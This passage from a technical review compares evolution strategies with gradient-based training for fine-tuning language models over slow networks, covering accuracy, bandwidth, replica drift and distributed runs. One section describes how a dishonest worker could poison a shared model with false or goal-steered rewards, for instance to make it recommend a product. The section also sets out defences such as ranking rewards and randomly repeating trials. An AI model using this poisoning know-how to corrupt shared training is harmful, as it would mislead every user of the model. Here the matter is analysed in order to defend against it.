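If pairs tie independently, all $N$ pairs in an update tie with probability $q^N$. In these tests, two to five pairs were enough for a 95% chance that at least one gave a signal. That rules out ties as the main reason for the two-pair collapse described earlier. Without reward normalization, two pairs raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to about 55% on GSM8K. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not collapse on GSM8K, but it did not improve either, so a signal in most updates does not guarantee progress.

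Ties are a bigger problem when the model almost always fails. If it solves one problem in 500 and each trial contains 16 problems, about 97% of trials score zero. If the trials in each pair are also independent, about 94% of pairs tie, and it takes 48 pairs to have a 95% chance that at least one doesn't. Larger batches and partial credit both reduce ties. Qiu and colleagues' Countdown reward includes a small bonus for giving the answer in the requested format. This probably helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which at first solved only one puzzle in a thousand.

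### Solution coverage and forgetting

Accuracy on a single attempt can hide a loss of variety. If a program can check answers, a user may prefer a model that finds the solution once in 100 attempts to one that always gives the same wrong answer. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ recorded answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

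$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared this coverage of solutions after ES and RL on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, RL tended to do better with a single attempt, but ES typically caught up at two attempts and did better with more. With many attempts, ES models still did better than the model they started from, while some RL models did worse. Voting, which means taking the most common answer from many attempts, also helped ES more than RL.

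The team then counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and lost through training. Both totals are small compared with the improvement in accuracy, so a gained problem is presumably one that the original model never solved in any attempt.

| Test | Gained with ES | Gained with RL | Lost with ES | Lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
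| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

RL lost about twice as many problems as it gained, while ES gained over three times as many as it lost. In more than a quarter of the losses under RL, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. But the RL model was Oat-Zero, a public model with its own training recipe. A recipe designed to preserve variety might have lost fewer problems.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the task, a problem called forgetting. Qiu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this from a test that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for short answers. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original model's. With the settings from Countdown, ES earned a reward of 0.89 out of 1 with a divergence of 0.27. The best GRPO runs that still gave sensible answers earned 0.88 to 0.91 with divergences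 of 1.4 to 1.6. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but those trained with ES did not. ES results also varied much less over four repeated runs.

Hayes and colleagues cite a similar finding by Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), that ES changes the model's outputs on the training task less than RL does. All three studies come from Cognizant AI Lab, which develops the method. None of these results shows whether ES damages other skills. The random drift described earlier had little effect on the training task, but it could harm skills such as translation or programming. Hayes and colleagues counted lost problems only in maths, and the test of short answers used eight simple questions, so neither would detect such damage.

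### Training from scratch

Training with ES is harder when the model starts from random parameters, because the argument for a low effective rank depends on pre-training. Sarkar and colleagues tried this with a small recurrent model that uses only 8-bit integers, has six layers of width 256, and predicts text one character at a time. They scored it by bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's predictions. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 8.

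The team varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while keeping 16 text sequences per update. With the largest population, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones. The best run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The transformer used plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam, so a better-tuned baseline might well have beaten the evolved model.

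A population this large could also remove the savings in traffic. If every trial had its own 12-byte message, one update would require sending 12.6 megabytes. A model of this size probably has only a few million parameters, so its gradient would be smaller than the messages combined.

Chaubard and colleagues reduced the number of parameters in each search by splitting the model. They first trained one small recurrent network for 1,000 updates, then copied its body to start several "experts". Each expert used two-point trials to train on a different group of documents, and the experts exchanged nothing. The program predicts text by averaging the probabilities from the most suitable experts.

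Halving the number of parameters halves the squared error relative to the gradient, by the error formula given earlier. The table compares models with 8.44 million parameters in total after about 150 GPU-hours. The losses are in nats per byte (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Model | Directions per update | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 each | 1.76 |
| Single model | 64 | 2.00 |
| Single model | 256 | 2.11 |
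| Single model | 1,024 | 2.00 |
| Single model, the team's version of EGGROLL | – | 2.21 |

Part of the two experts' advantage came from completing 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour, because each was smaller and did not wait for the other. They were still ahead after the same number of updates (30,000 per expert), at 1.87 against 2.00. They also did better in all three repeats of a shorter comparison, by about 0.04 each time.

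Experts trained independently don't need to communicate during training, whatever the training method. Chaubard and colleagues took the idea from an earlier system that trained separate transformers with gradients. With 8.44 million parameters, even a full gradient is only 17 megabytes, which takes about 1.4 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The team also used an exact gradient for the output layer in the first stage, so the models did not learn entirely from random trials.

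An 8-billion-parameter model is about 950 times larger than these models, and the error for a given number of directions grows in proportion to model size. A version with 256 experts reached 1.68, only 0.03 better than one with eight, and used about 60 times as much computation. These results give little reason to expect that scattered machines could train a large model from scratch by exchanging scalars.

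### How many workers an update can use

The published fine-tuning runs suggest how much work there is to share. The table shows the number of trials and the total message size, assuming 12 bytes per trial.

| Run | Trials per update | Updates | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, up to 8B | 30 | 500 | 180 KB |
| Sudoku, 3B | 32 | 2,500 | 960 KB |
| ARC-AGI, 14B | 50 | 1,500 | 900 KB |
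| GSM8K with EGGROLL, 7B | up to 8,192 | 260 | up to 26 MB |

None of these runs used scattered machines, but a rough calculation shows how long the Countdown run might take with 30 of them. If each answer has 500 tokens and each worker's GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second in total, a trial of 200 answers takes 50 seconds, and 500 updates take about 7 hours. At the speed assumed earlier, reconstructing the perturbations of an 8-billion-parameter model adds 20 minutes. A network delay of 0.1 seconds per update adds less than a minute. Sending the full gradient 500 times at 100 megabits per second would take more than a week.

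Writing the answers takes most of the time, so the slowest worker slows training more than the network does. Answers vary in length, and the maths runs allowed up to 3,000 tokens. A limit on length, like the one Salimans and colleagues put on their games, would keep one long answer from holding up the others.

The workers also need enough memory to run the model. An 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 gigabytes, fits on some home graphics cards, while a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes. Using 8-bit integers would halve these figures. Sarkar and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and it could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. It recovered some of its ability after they trained the compressed model directly with EGGROLL to imitate the original.

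More than 30 workers could join without changing the method. With 60, two workers could share each perturbation and answer 100 puzzles each, which would halve the time per trial. The 6,000 answers in an update limit the number of useful workers to 6,000, but the gains would shrink long before that, because every worker must still rebuild 30 perturbations and GPUs are inefficient when they generate only a few answers at a time.

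Workers could also test more perturbations. Rebuilding 8,192 ordinary perturbations of a 7-billion-parameter model would take almost 10 minutes at the assumed speed. EGGROLL's thin matrices need far fewer random numbers. Adding up the perturbations takes about 115 trillion arithmetic operations, or roughly a second on a GPU that performs 100 trillion per second.

It is less clear how much faster the model would learn, since Dailey and colleagues' plateau at about 30 perturbations may only be due to their fixed learning rate. EGGROLL's GSM8K run used up to 8,192 perturbations and completed 260 updates, about half as many updates as the Countdown runs, but it used a different model and task. To find out how many scattered workers are useful, researchers would need to train one model on one task with populations from 30 to several thousand, tune the learning rate for each, and compare how many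 updates each needs to reach the same score.

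## What released code sends, and what can go wrong

A program can fine-tune well with ES and still send the whole model over the network at every update. In Sarkar and colleagues' Algorithm 1, the workers share only scores, rebuild one another's perturbations and update their own copies of the model, as in the 2017 design. But in the program they describe for their transformer experiments, one process computes the update and broadcasts the new parameters to every other copy.

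### Sending the whole model back

Other recent programs follow the second pattern. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ES that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Its workers return their average rewards, then the main worker applies the update and synchronizes the full parameters with the other workers.

*ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sends the parameters twice per update. It first creates a nearby model by taking a small step in the direction that should lower the reward. It then runs a second population around that model and uses the results to update the original one. The main process broadcasts both the nearby model and the updated one.

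Qiu and colleagues list seven implementation details, but none covers how the other processes get the updated model. DART-ES builds on this implementation and ends each step with a synchronization, which suggests that the original may do so too.

The table shows what each worker would receive per update with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 bytes per parameter. For Algorithm 1, it assumes 30 trials, 4-byte scores and seeds agreed in advance.

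| Program | Workers send | Workers receive | Amount received |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGGROLL, Algorithm 1 | Scores | Scores | 120 bytes |
| EGGROLL for transformers | Scores | All parameters | 16 GB |
| DART-ES | Rewards | All parameters | 16 GB |
| ESSAM | Rewards | All parameters, twice | 32 GB |

A good result from one of these programs therefore doesn't by itself show that training works at low bandwidth. Over 500 updates at 16 gigabytes each, a worker would receive 8 terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, that would take more than seven days, as it would with full gradients.

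Broadcasting makes sense in a data centre. The 3.2-terabit link from the first section carries 16 gigabytes in 0.04 seconds, while rebuilding 30 perturbations takes 2.4 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. At that rebuilding speed, broadcasting is faster on any link above about 53 gigabits per second.

None of these methods needs the broadcast. If ESSAM ran 60 trials in each of its two populations, its processes could exchange 1,440 bytes of seeds and rewards and compute both models themselves. Each process would generate 180 perturbations: 60 to reach the nearby model, 60 to return and 60 for the update. This would take about 14 seconds, compared with 43 minutes to receive 32 gigabytes over the slow link.

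DART-ES needs more than one number per trial, because it weights each problem according to how many perturbed models have just solved it. If answers are either right or wrong, one bit per problem is enough. In the main DART-ES maths experiment, each of 30 perturbed models answered batches of up to 1,024 problems. The results come to at most 128 bytes per trial and 3.8 kilobytes per update, which is far smaller than the model.

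For populations of more than a million, Sarkar and colleagues built another program that compresses the scores. Each mirrored pair of trials yields +1, 0 or −1, depending on which trial did better, and the program packs five of these values into a byte. The results for 1,048,576 trials take up about 105 kilobytes plus a small header for each batch, instead of the 12.6 megabytes calculated earlier for separate messages. The small integer model they trained this way has 4.9 million one-byte parameters, so the scores also take up much less space than the model. But their description covers only the messages from the workers to the coordinator, not how the workers get the updated model.

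### Why identical copies drift apart

A broadcast also overwrites any errors that have built up in the workers' copies. Without it, every worker must compute the same billions of numbers independently.

First, the workers' random generators have to match. A library may use one algorithm on CPUs and another on GPUs, so the same seed produces different numbers. Even with the same algorithm, the order of the numbers on a GPU can depend on how many processing units the chip has. Converting the numbers to a normal distribution uses functions such as logarithms, and their results can differ in the last digit between chips. That difference does little harm, but a different sequence makes a worker's trials useless, because the other workers apply its rewards to perturbations it never tested.

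Rounding is harder to avoid. Two workers that add the same perturbations in a different order can end up with different models. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to a parameter of 1.00 three times. Each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the parameter never changes. If the computer adds the three small numbers first, it gets 0.012, and the parameter becomes 1.01.

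This affects realistic updates with 16-bit numbers. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 and 30 perturbations for Countdown, so one perturbation typically moves a parameter by about 0.000017. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values near 0.02 are about 0.000122 apart, and adding less than half that gap has no effect. If the program stored its parameters in bfloat16 and added one perturbation at a time, it would lose most contributions to a parameter of this size. Summing all 30 first would typically give 0.000091, enough to change the parameter about half the time. Float16, another 16-bit format, has gaps an eighth as large in this range, so most single contributions would have some effect.

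Copies can also diverge on identical machines. The programs of DART-ES, ESSAM, and Qiu and colleagues add noise to the stored parameters and subtract it after the trial, which can leave rounding errors. With three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0200 to a parameter of 0.00123 gives 0.0212, and subtracting the noise gives 0.0012, which is missing the original last digit. Each worker tests different noise, so each loses different digits. EGGROLL avoids this problem because it doesn't change the stored parameters during a trial.

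Rounding differences between workers' copies of the model should grow slowly. Apart from rounding, every worker adds the same update regardless of the state of its copy, so existing differences persist but don't amplify themselves. If the new errors are random, the total difference grows with the square root of the number of updates. This may not harm the reward, since ES already tests models that differ much more from the current one. But the workers would no longer hold the same model, so they couldn't check one another's trials exactly.

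### Keeping the copies identical

A counter-based generator avoids most of the problems with random numbers. It computes entry number $j$ directly from the seed and $j$, not from the previous number as an ordinary generator does, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the work or on how many processors share it. Sarkar and colleagues use such a generator. When a model is split across several GPUs, as in their transformer program, each GPU can generate just the entries for its own part.

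The workers still need an identical conversion to a normal distribution. They could avoid the conversion by using perturbations of +1 and −1, which take one random bit per entry. They could also look up rounded normal values in a table, as the integer version of EGGROLL does. The table takes up memory, and every worker needs the same one before training starts.

A fixed order of addition makes sums repeatable, but it slows the GPU, which normally adds whichever partial results are ready. It also conflicts with EGGROLL's fast update, which combines all the perturbations in one large matrix multiplication where the order of addition depends on the chip and the library.

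Integers solve the ordering problem because integer addition has no rounding. EGGROLL's integer version adds up the contributions of all the perturbations for each parameter and compares the total with a threshold. If three perturbations contribute 200, 350 and 90, the total is 640 in any order. With a threshold of 500, the parameter goes up by one step, say from 12 to 13. A total between −500 and 500 would leave it unchanged.

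However, the model has to work with integer parameters, and converting the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier badly damaged it. When Sarkar and colleagues retrained that model, they also used Adam and stored its history in 16-bit floating-point numbers. The program then rounds Adam's proposal to a step of −1, 0 or +1. If a tiny rounding difference puts two workers' proposals on opposite sides of a threshold, their parameters will differ by a whole step. Integer parameters therefore guarantee identical copies only if the rest of the update is exact too.

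The workers could also keep the model in its usual format and use integers only to sum the perturbations. They would round each weighted perturbation to a multiple of a very small number, add these multiples exactly, then apply the total to the model once. This would need extra memory for the sum, but only for one layer at a time.

A worker can remove errors introduced during trials by keeping an untouched copy of the model and reloading it after each trial. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the copy takes another 16 gigabytes of memory or disk space.

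A checksum detects whatever these measures miss. Each worker computes a short number, perhaps 32 bytes, from all its parameters and compares it with the others'. A mismatch means that something has gone wrong, but only if the arithmetic is exact, because otherwise the checksums will almost always differ anyway. Separate checksums for each layer show which part to replace. The checksums are tiny to send, but each worker must read the whole model to compute them, so it might do this only every 50 or 100 updates.

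The workers can then resynchronize occasionally instead of at every step. Sending one full copy every 100 updates transfers 80 gigabytes per worker over 500 updates, which takes 1.8 hours at 100 megabits per second. This is far less than seven days, but it averages 160 megabytes per update, about four times the 38-megabyte LoRA gradient from the first section. A run that needs regular resynchronization therefore loses most of the advantage of exchanging scalars.

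### Slow, missing and late workers

Trial times can vary widely even on identical machines. In its code-writing experiment, DART-ES used batches of 128 problems and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. At the 2,000 tokens per second assumed earlier, a trial takes about 4 minutes if the answers average 4,000 tokens and 35 minutes if they all reach the limit.

ES can usually skip a slow worker, because the estimate is an average over whichever trials arrive. Losing one of 30 independent trials raises the expected squared error by about 3%. Skipping is safe if the worker is slow because of its hardware or connection. But if it is slow because its perturbed model writes long answers, skipping it favours models that write short ones, and training may gradually discourage careful reasoning. A faster machine can repeat the trial from its seed to avoid this bias, though this means waiting longer.

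If one worker leaves a trial out of an update, all of them must, or their parameters will no longer match. In the three-worker example from earlier, suppose worker 1 never receives worker 3's reward of −4.61 and computes the update from the other two. It then subtracts a mean of −4.815 instead of −4.7467, which also changes the weights of the two perturbations it knows about. Its parameters move to about $(0.985, 2.008)$, while the other workers' parameters move to $(0.990, 1.937)$. If all three leave out the missing reward, they make less progress, but their parameters still match.

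A coordinator can keep the workers in agreement by setting a deadline and then sending a list of the trials that count, which takes only one bit per trial. Without a coordinator, a worker cannot determine whether a missing message is lost or just late, or whether its neighbours have received it. The workers could take turns sending the list, but every update would then have to wait for another message to cross the network.

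Workers can still use a reward that arrives late by applying it in a later update, provided they all give it the same weight. The model will have changed by then, but delays of a few updates did no visible harm in the *SeedFlood* test described earlier.

A worker that joins late can replay the log or download a current copy of the model. At the speeds used above, replaying one update takes 2.4 seconds and downloading the model takes 1,280 seconds, so downloading is faster if the worker has missed more than about 530 updates. The worker may also need more than the parameters. With Adam, it needs the history of past updates, and with DART-ES, it needs the record of how often the population has solved each problem, because this record determines the weights and which problems to repeat.

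### What one false reward can do

A dishonest worker in seed-and-scalar exchange can only choose how far the others move along one perturbation, whereas in gradient training it can send any list of numbers. This restriction is much weaker than it seems, because there may be no limit on the size of the scalar it sends.

One message with a wrong reward can ruin the model. If worker 3 in the example reports a reward of 1,000 instead of −4.61, the mean reward rises to about 330, and the update moves the model to about $(0.99, -333)$, where the true reward is around −111,000.

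Dividing by the standard deviation, as Qiu and colleagues and DART-ES do, prevents such a huge step. The squares of the normalized rewards add up to the number of trials $N$, and none of the rewards can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$ in size, which is 5.4 for 30 trials. But an extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other normalized rewards. A false reward can then account for up to $(N-1)/N$ of the total squared weight, or 97% for 30 trials, so the step has a normal length but goes almost entirely in the direction chosen by whoever sent the false reward.

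Rejecting impossible rewards only partly solves the problem. Suppose 29 honest workers report accuracies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the liar reports 1.00. That score is possible, so it would not be rejected, but after normalization it is about 5.2 and still accounts for 90% of the squared weight.

Rank transformation limits the damage much more. In a stock trading experiment, Sarkar and colleagues made training less sensitive to outliers by replacing profits with ranks spaced evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With 30 trials, the top rank has 9% of the squared weight, whatever number the worker reported. The experiment dealt with unusual profits rather than dishonest workers, so it didn't test ranking as a defence against attacks. The +1, 0 or −1 votes in their integer version limit the damage further, because a false vote counts no more than an honest one. Both methods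 discard information about how much better one trial was than another.

Neither helps if one person controls many workers. An attacker who ran 10 of the 30 trials could claim the ten highest ranks in every update.

An attacker can also steer the model toward its own goal, such as recommending a certain product, by scoring its perturbations on that goal and reporting the scores as rewards. Its contributions would then be an ES estimate of the gradient for that goal. If it ran one of every 30 trials and its scores were on a similar scale to the others, its goal would get about a thirtieth of the total weight in training the shared model. The estimate from each update is very noisy, but so are the other participants' estimates, and the effects add up over hundreds of updates.

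The attack is stronger if workers pick their own seeds, because an attacker could try thousands of perturbations in private and submit the one that best serves its purpose. Computing each seed from the round and the worker's number, as described earlier, prevents this.

### Repeating a trial to check it

A worker can check another worker's reported reward by repeating the trial. It rebuilds the perturbation from the seed, adds it to its own copy of the model, runs the model on the same questions and compares the rewards. It needs no gradient and no special access to the other worker's machine.

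A worker can check another's reward exactly only if both start from the same model and produce the same answers. Qiu and colleagues always choose the most likely token, so repeating a trial under identical conditions gives the same reward. DART-ES chose tokens partly at random in its code-writing experiment, so a checker would also need the seed for those choices. Even without random choices, rounding differences between chips can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then differ. A checker using another type of GPU has to tolerate small differences in reward, so a worker could slightly misreport a reward without being caught.

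Grading the submitted answers takes less compute than repeating the trial, but it doesn't prove that the perturbed model produced them. A dishonest worker could get correct answers to 200 puzzles from a stronger model.

Repeating every trial would double the computation, while random checks add much less. If checkers repeat a random 5% of trials, a worker that reports false rewards for 60 trials has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, since $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$. Random checks are a good defence against a worker that skips its trials and invents plausible rewards, because it has to keep lying. They are weaker against a single extreme lie, which has a 95% chance of going undetected. They therefore work well alongside ranks, which limit the damage from such a lie.

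The DART-ES and ESSAM algorithms include no such checks and use every reward as received, which is reasonable when one team owns all the machines. A run that includes strangers' machines would also need a way to undo a false reward discovered later. Workers can do this from the log by recomputing the affected update without the false reward and applying the difference. Later rewards would still come from trials of the damaged model, so after a serious attack it would be safer to resume from the last good version.

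In federated learning, other workers usually cannot repeat a client's trial to check its reward. They can rebuild the perturbed model, but they cannot compute the reward without the client's private questions or documents.

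## Comparison with gradient training over the internet

Since 2024, several groups have used gradient training over the internet for models with billions of parameters, exchanging updates less often and compressing them rather than sending a full gradient at every step. Sending full gradients over home connections would be far too slow for a large model. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train over links of 60 megabits per second.

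### Many local steps, then one exchange

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Jaghouar and colleagues used it to train INTELLECT-1. Each DiLoCo round has four steps.

1. Every worker starts from the same model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own data for up to 500 ordinary gradient steps, without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and shares the difference.
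4. The workers average the differences and use the average to update the old model, with momentum that carries over part of the earlier updates.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers finish their local steps at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so without momentum the shared value becomes 0.92.

Workers can also compress the differences. INTELLECT-1 used one byte per number instead of four and exchanged once every 100 steps, which reduced traffic by a factor of 400. SparseLoCo, a later method, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction by a factor of about 146.

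Each worker saves the changes it doesn't send and adds them to the next difference. If it can send only one of the changes 0.5 and 0.3, it sends 0.5 and saves 0.3. If the next changes are 0.2 and 0.3, adding the saved 0.3 raises the second to 0.6, so the worker sends that one. Small but persistent changes therefore reach the other workers. SparseLoCo also shrinks the saved amount slightly each round.

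Learning is less efficient when workers train separately for many steps. Epoch AI cites results in which increasing the number of workers from one to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extending this trend suggests 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a data centre. In tests with a 150-million-parameter model, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found that eight workers eventually produced a better model than one, but did not speed up early training. This could be a drawback for fine-tuning, which is usually short, although those tests, unlike fine-tuning, did not start from a trained model.

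### Training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens over 42 days in late 2024. Up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each took part at once, on three continents. They computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges. When all the machines were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds, so they spent 96% of their time computing. When they were spread around the world, it took 469 seconds, and the share of time spent computing fell to 83%.

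These machines had fast connections. With 14 of them, each has to send almost 19 gigabytes per exchange. At 100 megabits per second, that would take about 25 minutes, and the share of time spent computing would fall to about 60%.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and 16.9 on average. They took 30 local steps in 20 minutes, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing.

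That result doesn't apply to an ordinary home connection. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but a compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to upload at the 110-megabit limit. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would bring the times much closer to the reported 70 seconds. Each participant also has to download the other 19 updates. At 100 megabits per second, this would take 50 minutes, more than twice as long as the local training.

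Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on some other tests. The research newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) says Covenant-72B would have been welcome in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit dated now.

A training run over the internet can also transfer its data successfully and still produce a poor model. Nous Research, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, calls Consilience 40B the largest distributed pre-training run up to that point, by both parameters and data. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, its checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. INTELLECT-1, which is a quarter of the size, scored 32.7%.

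### Splitting the model between machines

In all the runs above, each participant needed enough memory to train the whole model. For Covenant-72B, this meant at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Two newer projects instead use pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its outputs to the machine holding the next layers.

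Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, mostly with consumer GPUs, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. The team divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Several machines held copies of each stage, and averaging a small fraction of the parameters in the background kept the copies similar. For the same theoretical computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre with H100 GPUs.

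Orion-100B was a much shorter test of a larger model. Cruz works on the system behind it, so this is the developers' account. The developers split the model's 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, using 48 A100 GPUs in five American data centres. Uploads typically ran at 856 megabits per second. They stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. This shows that the system can train a model of this size, but the run was far too short to produce a useful one.

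The table estimates the total computation for each run, using the earlier figure of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6\times10^{22}$ | 83–96% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6\times10^{22}$ | – |
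| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6\times10^{20}$ | 81.8% |

No public training run over the internet seems to have exchanged only seeds and scalars, though a small or unannounced one would be easy to miss. The evidence for this method still comes from simulated networks and data centres, while gradient methods have worked over real internet connections and with machines that leave without warning.

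### Reinforcement learning with remote workers

Most of these runs trained a model from scratch. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. It is closer to the fine-tuning that ES might take over, because it used reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

The remote workers downloaded the current model, wrote answers to problems and uploaded the answers with a proof that they had used the right model. A trusted cluster then computed all the gradients and sent out a new model. Each download was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The remote workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

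The cluster trained on answers from a model two or more steps old, so it could keep training while workers downloaded newer models and generated answers. In a smaller test, a delay of up to four steps did not slow learning. Downloading the 62-gigabyte model at 100 megabits per second would take 83 minutes. A training step took about 22 minutes, so the model would be nearly four steps old when it arrived.

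The gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024 and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test. The score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

ES would remove the repeated download and the central training cluster. Workers would download the model once, then keep it current with seeds and rewards. ES could also use INTELLECT-2's method of checking answers, which relies on proofs containing fingerprints of the model's internal values at regular points in the text. A checker runs the finished text through the model and compares the values, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, because the checker processes all the tokens in parallel.

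An ES checker could do the same with the perturbed model, which would take much less computing time than repeating the trial. The worker would have to upload its answers as well as its reward. 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take up roughly 400 kilobytes, which is still far smaller than a gradient.

### A time budget for an 8-billion-parameter model

The next table compares the time to send one message for an 8-billion-parameter model. SparseLoCo's compression factor of 146 is relative to 4-byte numbers, so its message is 219 megabytes. The LoRA row uses the 38-megabyte adapter from the first section, a large adapter for this model. The last row includes a 40-byte packet header.

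| Message | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 16 GB | 1,280 seconds | 36 hours |
| SparseLoCo difference | 219 MB | 17.5 seconds | 29 minutes |
| LoRA gradient | 38 MB | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Seed and scalar | 52 bytes | network delay | network delay |

The time for a whole run also depends on how often the workers exchange messages and how long they compute. In the Countdown run described earlier, each of 30 workers spends 50 seconds per update generating 200 answers. With ES, each worker must also rebuild 30 perturbations.

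Earlier examples assumed that a GPU could generate 100 billion random numbers per second, but published timings suggest lower speeds. *SeedFlood* reports 1,432 milliseconds for 16 perturbations of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, or 30 billion random numbers per second. Replay times from Qin and colleagues imply just under 50 billion per second on a V100 and about 4 billion on a laptop chip. At 30 billion per second, rebuilding takes 8 seconds, so an ES update takes 58 seconds plus the network delay.

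Gradient training also has to generate the answers. Computing the gradient from them takes another 48 seconds on a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second. The table assumes that every method needs 500 updates. This is reasonable for Countdown, where Qiu and colleagues allowed ES and reinforcement learning the same number of answers and ES did at least as well. The exchange times include receiving the other workers' results and an assumed network delay of 0.1 seconds per ES update.

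| Method | Computing | Exchanges at 100 Mbit/s | Exchanges at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, every update | 13.6 hours | 14 days | 3.9 years |
| SparseLoCo, every 30 updates | 13.6 hours | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
| LoRA gradients, every update | 13.6 hours | 49 minutes | 3.4 days |
| LoRA gradients, every 30 updates | 13.6 hours | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Seeds and scalars, every update | 8.1 hours | 1 minute | 1 minute |

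Every worker also has to download the original model once, which takes as long as receiving one full gradient. On the slower link, this takes 36 hours, more than four times as long as the whole ES run. The low traffic of ES is therefore most useful on slow links if workers already have the model, perhaps on a disk or from an earlier job.

At 100 megabits per second, occasional LoRA exchanges take so little time that bandwidth is not a reason to choose ES. ES still finishes sooner in this example because it skips the gradient calculation, but it would lose this advantage if it needed 70% more updates.

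Reinforcement learning may not work well with 30 local steps between exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues list combining reinforcement learning with DiLoCo as future work. Training with full gradients or SparseLoCo also requires much more memory than ES, so many home machines could not run either method.

### Where seeds and scalars help

ES has its clearest advantage on extremely slow links. At 10 kilobits per second, as on some radio links, the LoRA run with occasional exchanges would spend almost 12 days sending data, while the ES run would spend about 11 minutes. Few machines with a GPU that can run an 8-billion-parameter model have such a slow connection, but someone might choose to use very little bandwidth for other reasons.

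Small messages are also more of an advantage when there are many workers. If 1,000 workers used SparseLoCo as in Covenant-72B, each would have to download 219 gigabytes per exchange, unless a server combined the updates first. This would take almost five hours at 100 megabits per second. With ES, the seeds and scalars would total 52 kilobytes. However, rebuilding 1,000 ordinary perturbations would take over four minutes per update, so ES would need the structured perturbations of SeedFlood or EGGROLL, which take less computation to rebuild.

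Adding workers helps only if the model learns faster from more trials. Ba and colleagues found that ES needs smaller populations for larger models. This reduces the computation ES needs, but it may also leave less work to share among many machines.

ES can also train on objectives that have no gradient, such as right-or-wrong rewards. Reinforcement learning can use these rewards too, but it requires backpropagation through the model. ES only needs to run the model, so it can train on devices that lack the memory or software for backpropagation, and it can train models that use only integers.

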